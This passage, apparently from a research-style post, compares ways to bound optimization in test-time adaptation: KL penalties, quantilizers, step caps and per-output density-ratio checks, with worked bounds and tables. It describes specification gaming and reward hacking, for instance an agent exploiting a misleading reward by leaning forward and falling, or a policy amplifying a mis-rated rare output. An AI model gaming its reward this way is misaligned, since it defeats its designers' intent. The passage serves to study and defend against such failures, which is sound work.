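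The last column shows a worst case, and most adaptations would use the budget differently. But if the scorer mistakenly rates one rare output far above everything else, the most efficient way to raise the average score is to make that output more common. Heavy-tailed rewards make this problem more extreme.

A KL penalty can be safer than a KL budget. The best model under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and then rescales. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely. With $\lambda = 0.43$, that factor is about 10, the same as for the quantilizer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is about 22,000. This limit depends on rewards being bounded and on training reaching the best model, which a handful of gradient steps may not do.

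### When quantilization gives the best guarantee

The quantilizer's cost bound assumes that the utility function leaves out only costs. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines what happens if it also leaves out benefits. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. People demonstrate the task, and their actions form the base distribution. Carey assumes that the implicit reward lowers the true performance of these demonstrations by at most $k$ on average.

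If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed $c$, a quantilizer loses at most

$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, the bound is 10 if there are no hidden benefits and 55 if they can be as large as 5. Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because an average loss of 1 might then combine many actions that do unnoticed good with a few disastrous ones, which the quantilizer might select.

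If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, copying the base distribution exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, either copying the demonstrations or fully optimizing the explicit reward gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

In a companion post, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey doubts that hidden benefits are bounded for an AI with a fully general task, because its actions could have enormous good or bad effects. He thinks the assumption might hold for some narrower tasks, but only if doing slightly better than a human demonstrator is enough and the AI doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer.

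He also warns against adding a reward for imitation to the explicit reward, because a system that maximizes the sum tends to settle on a single action. If that action had a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, it is now a million times as likely, and the hidden loss could be a million times as large.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the explicit reward was for leaning forward. A reinforcement-learning agent learned to lean forward and fall over. In all three tasks, the agents that maximized the explicit reward did badly at the intended task, and the quantilizers did better.

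The comparison with plain imitation is less favorable. A 1 percent quantilizer clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gives a guarantee. The guarantee is a lower limit on performance and doesn't imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation. The pinball data contained only 380 recorded games, so the top 1 percent was about four games.

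Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. They only approximate the definition, and the training doesn't guarantee that every action's probability stays at or below $1/q$ times its base probability. A model that takes gradient steps on its own best answers at test time would have the same weakness.

### Setting $q$ by the reliability of the proxy

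A smaller $q$ raises the proxy score but weakens the guarantee. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes choosing $q$ based on how reliable the proxy is. Gillen credits a simpler version of this approach to Taylor.

Suppose the proxy differs from the true utility by $\varepsilon$ on average over the base distribution. The size of the error is never negative, so we can treat it as a cost. Under the quantilizer, the average error is then at most $\varepsilon/q$, which gives

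$$\text{average true utility} \ge \text{average proxy score} - \frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

The table applies this to normally distributed proxy scores with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and an average error of 0.1.

| $q$ | Average proxy score | Most that errors can cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 18% | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
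| 10% | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

The guarantee is best when $q$ is about 18 percent. If the average error is only 0.01, the best $q$ is about 2.6 percent and the guaranteed utility rises to 1.9. A better proxy therefore justifies stronger optimization. Aouad and colleagues' rule similarly sets a KL budget according to the amount of preference data. A fixed step cap does not change with the quality of the proxy.

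Gillen's own version describes the proxy's reliability as a distribution over possible utility functions, with a limit on how wrong that distribution is likely to be. In his toy examples, the best policy is sometimes an ordinary quantilizer. In other cases it also leaves out the highest-scoring plans, because their estimates are too uncertain.

He suggests measuring reliability on examples held back from training. This works for common errors but can miss rare ones. If one output in a million is disastrous and the proxy rates it highly, a test set of 10,000 outputs has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. The measured $\varepsilon$ could then be small even though the true average error is large.

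One commenter on Gillen's post objected that it will always be tempting to optimize a little more, since each small increase seems harmless and nobody knows where the serious harm begins. Another pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some assumption about how the reward might be wrong. The choice of method therefore depends on which errors the developer expects. Quantilization suits a developer who knows that the average error is small but not where the errors are.

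### The base distribution and repeated decisions

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution, and the natural base for test-time adaptation is the starting model. If one in 1,000 of that model's answers is harmful, a 10 percent quantilizer may give a harmful answer one time in 100. According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly if ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

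The guarantee also weakens when a system quantilizes many decisions separately. If a disaster requires six unusual decisions in a row, a 10 percent quantilizer can make each of them ten times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely. To keep the factor for all six at 10, the system would have to choose from the top 68 percent each time. Choosing each token of a response separately is even worse, because even a 99 percent quantilizer allows a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 tokens.

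The problem disappears if each decision has its own cost that doesn't depend on the others, because the cost of each decision, and therefore the total, is then at most $1/q$ times what it was. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under a similar independence assumption. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent whose actions affect which situation it faces next.) Kosoy also gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in this setting. But the assumption excludes plans whose steps are dangerous only in combination.

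A developer can avoid the assumption by quantilizing over whole plans, but this takes a lot of computation when plans are long. Gillen suggests building a plan one action at a time, choosing each action based on the earlier ones so that the complete plan has the right probability. A commenter doubted that plans can often be broken down this way exactly. Gillen replied that an approximate breakdown might be enough, because a program can calculate how likely each finished plan should have been and reject some plans to correct the difference.

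### The case for a step cap

Although a step cap provides no guarantee, it has practical advantages over a quantilizer. It adds no computation, whereas a 10 percent quantilizer has to sample at least ten answers for each one it returns. It also needs no scoring function or trusted base distribution.

An outside party can also enforce a step cap easily. A company that runs test-time training for its customers can apply a ten-step cap without inspecting their data or judging whether their rewards are sensible, and an auditor can check the training logs to see whether the cap was followed. Measuring a density ratio, by contrast, requires both the original and the adapted weights, along with a record of how the system sampled its outputs.

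A step cap also limits drift reasonably well when the developer fixes the starting model, loss, optimizer, learning rate and number of samples per step. The developer can measure how far ten steps move the model on thousands of typical queries and expect similar results on similar queries. Fewer steps then usually mean less change, and in the experiments on reward models, stopping early worked about as well as a KL penalty. These measurements are weak evidence about unusual queries, particularly if a user is trying to find one that moves the model a long way.

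### Checking the density ratio of each output

A developer could combine a step cap with a check on each output. The system generates a response with the adapted model, then computes the probability that the starting model would have given the same response. If the adapted model's probability is at most $M$ times the starting model's, the system returns the response. Otherwise it returns a new response from the starting model.

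This gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. The adapted model contributes at most $M\,p(y)$ to the probability of returning $y$, since the check rejects anything above that. The replacements contribute at most $p(y)$. The total is therefore at most

$$(M+1)\,p(y)$$

With $M = 9$, no response is more than ten times as likely as under the starting model, and the expected cost is at most ten times as high. The proof doesn't depend on the number of steps, the learning rate or the loss, so both bounds hold even if the adaptation goes badly wrong. The same two probability calculations can also be used to estimate the KL divergence, which would show whether the model's typical behavior is drifting.

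The replacement has to come from the starting model. If the system instead kept drawing from the adapted model until a response passed the check, and 99 percent of responses failed, those that pass would become 100 times as likely. The limit would then rise from $M$ to $100M$.

The check limits useful changes as much as harmful ones. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the adapted model solves it every time, a system with $M = 9$ can solve it at most 1 percent of the time. To keep the full benefit, the developer would have to allow a 1,000-fold increase in probability and accept that the expected cost could rise by the same factor.

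Harmless changes in wording can also fail the check, because small changes to each token's probability multiply over a long response. A developer can't avoid this by checking only the total probability of the final answer or action, because that is a sum over too many possible lines of reasoning to calculate. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the final answer given the same reasoning would miss any change in the reasoning.

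The check also covers only one response at a time. If a system generates 512 responses that each pass with a limit of 10 and keeps the one with the highest score, the factor can reach 5,120. A limit on the final result must therefore account for the number of attempts. Likewise, an agent that takes many actions needs a single limit for the whole sequence.
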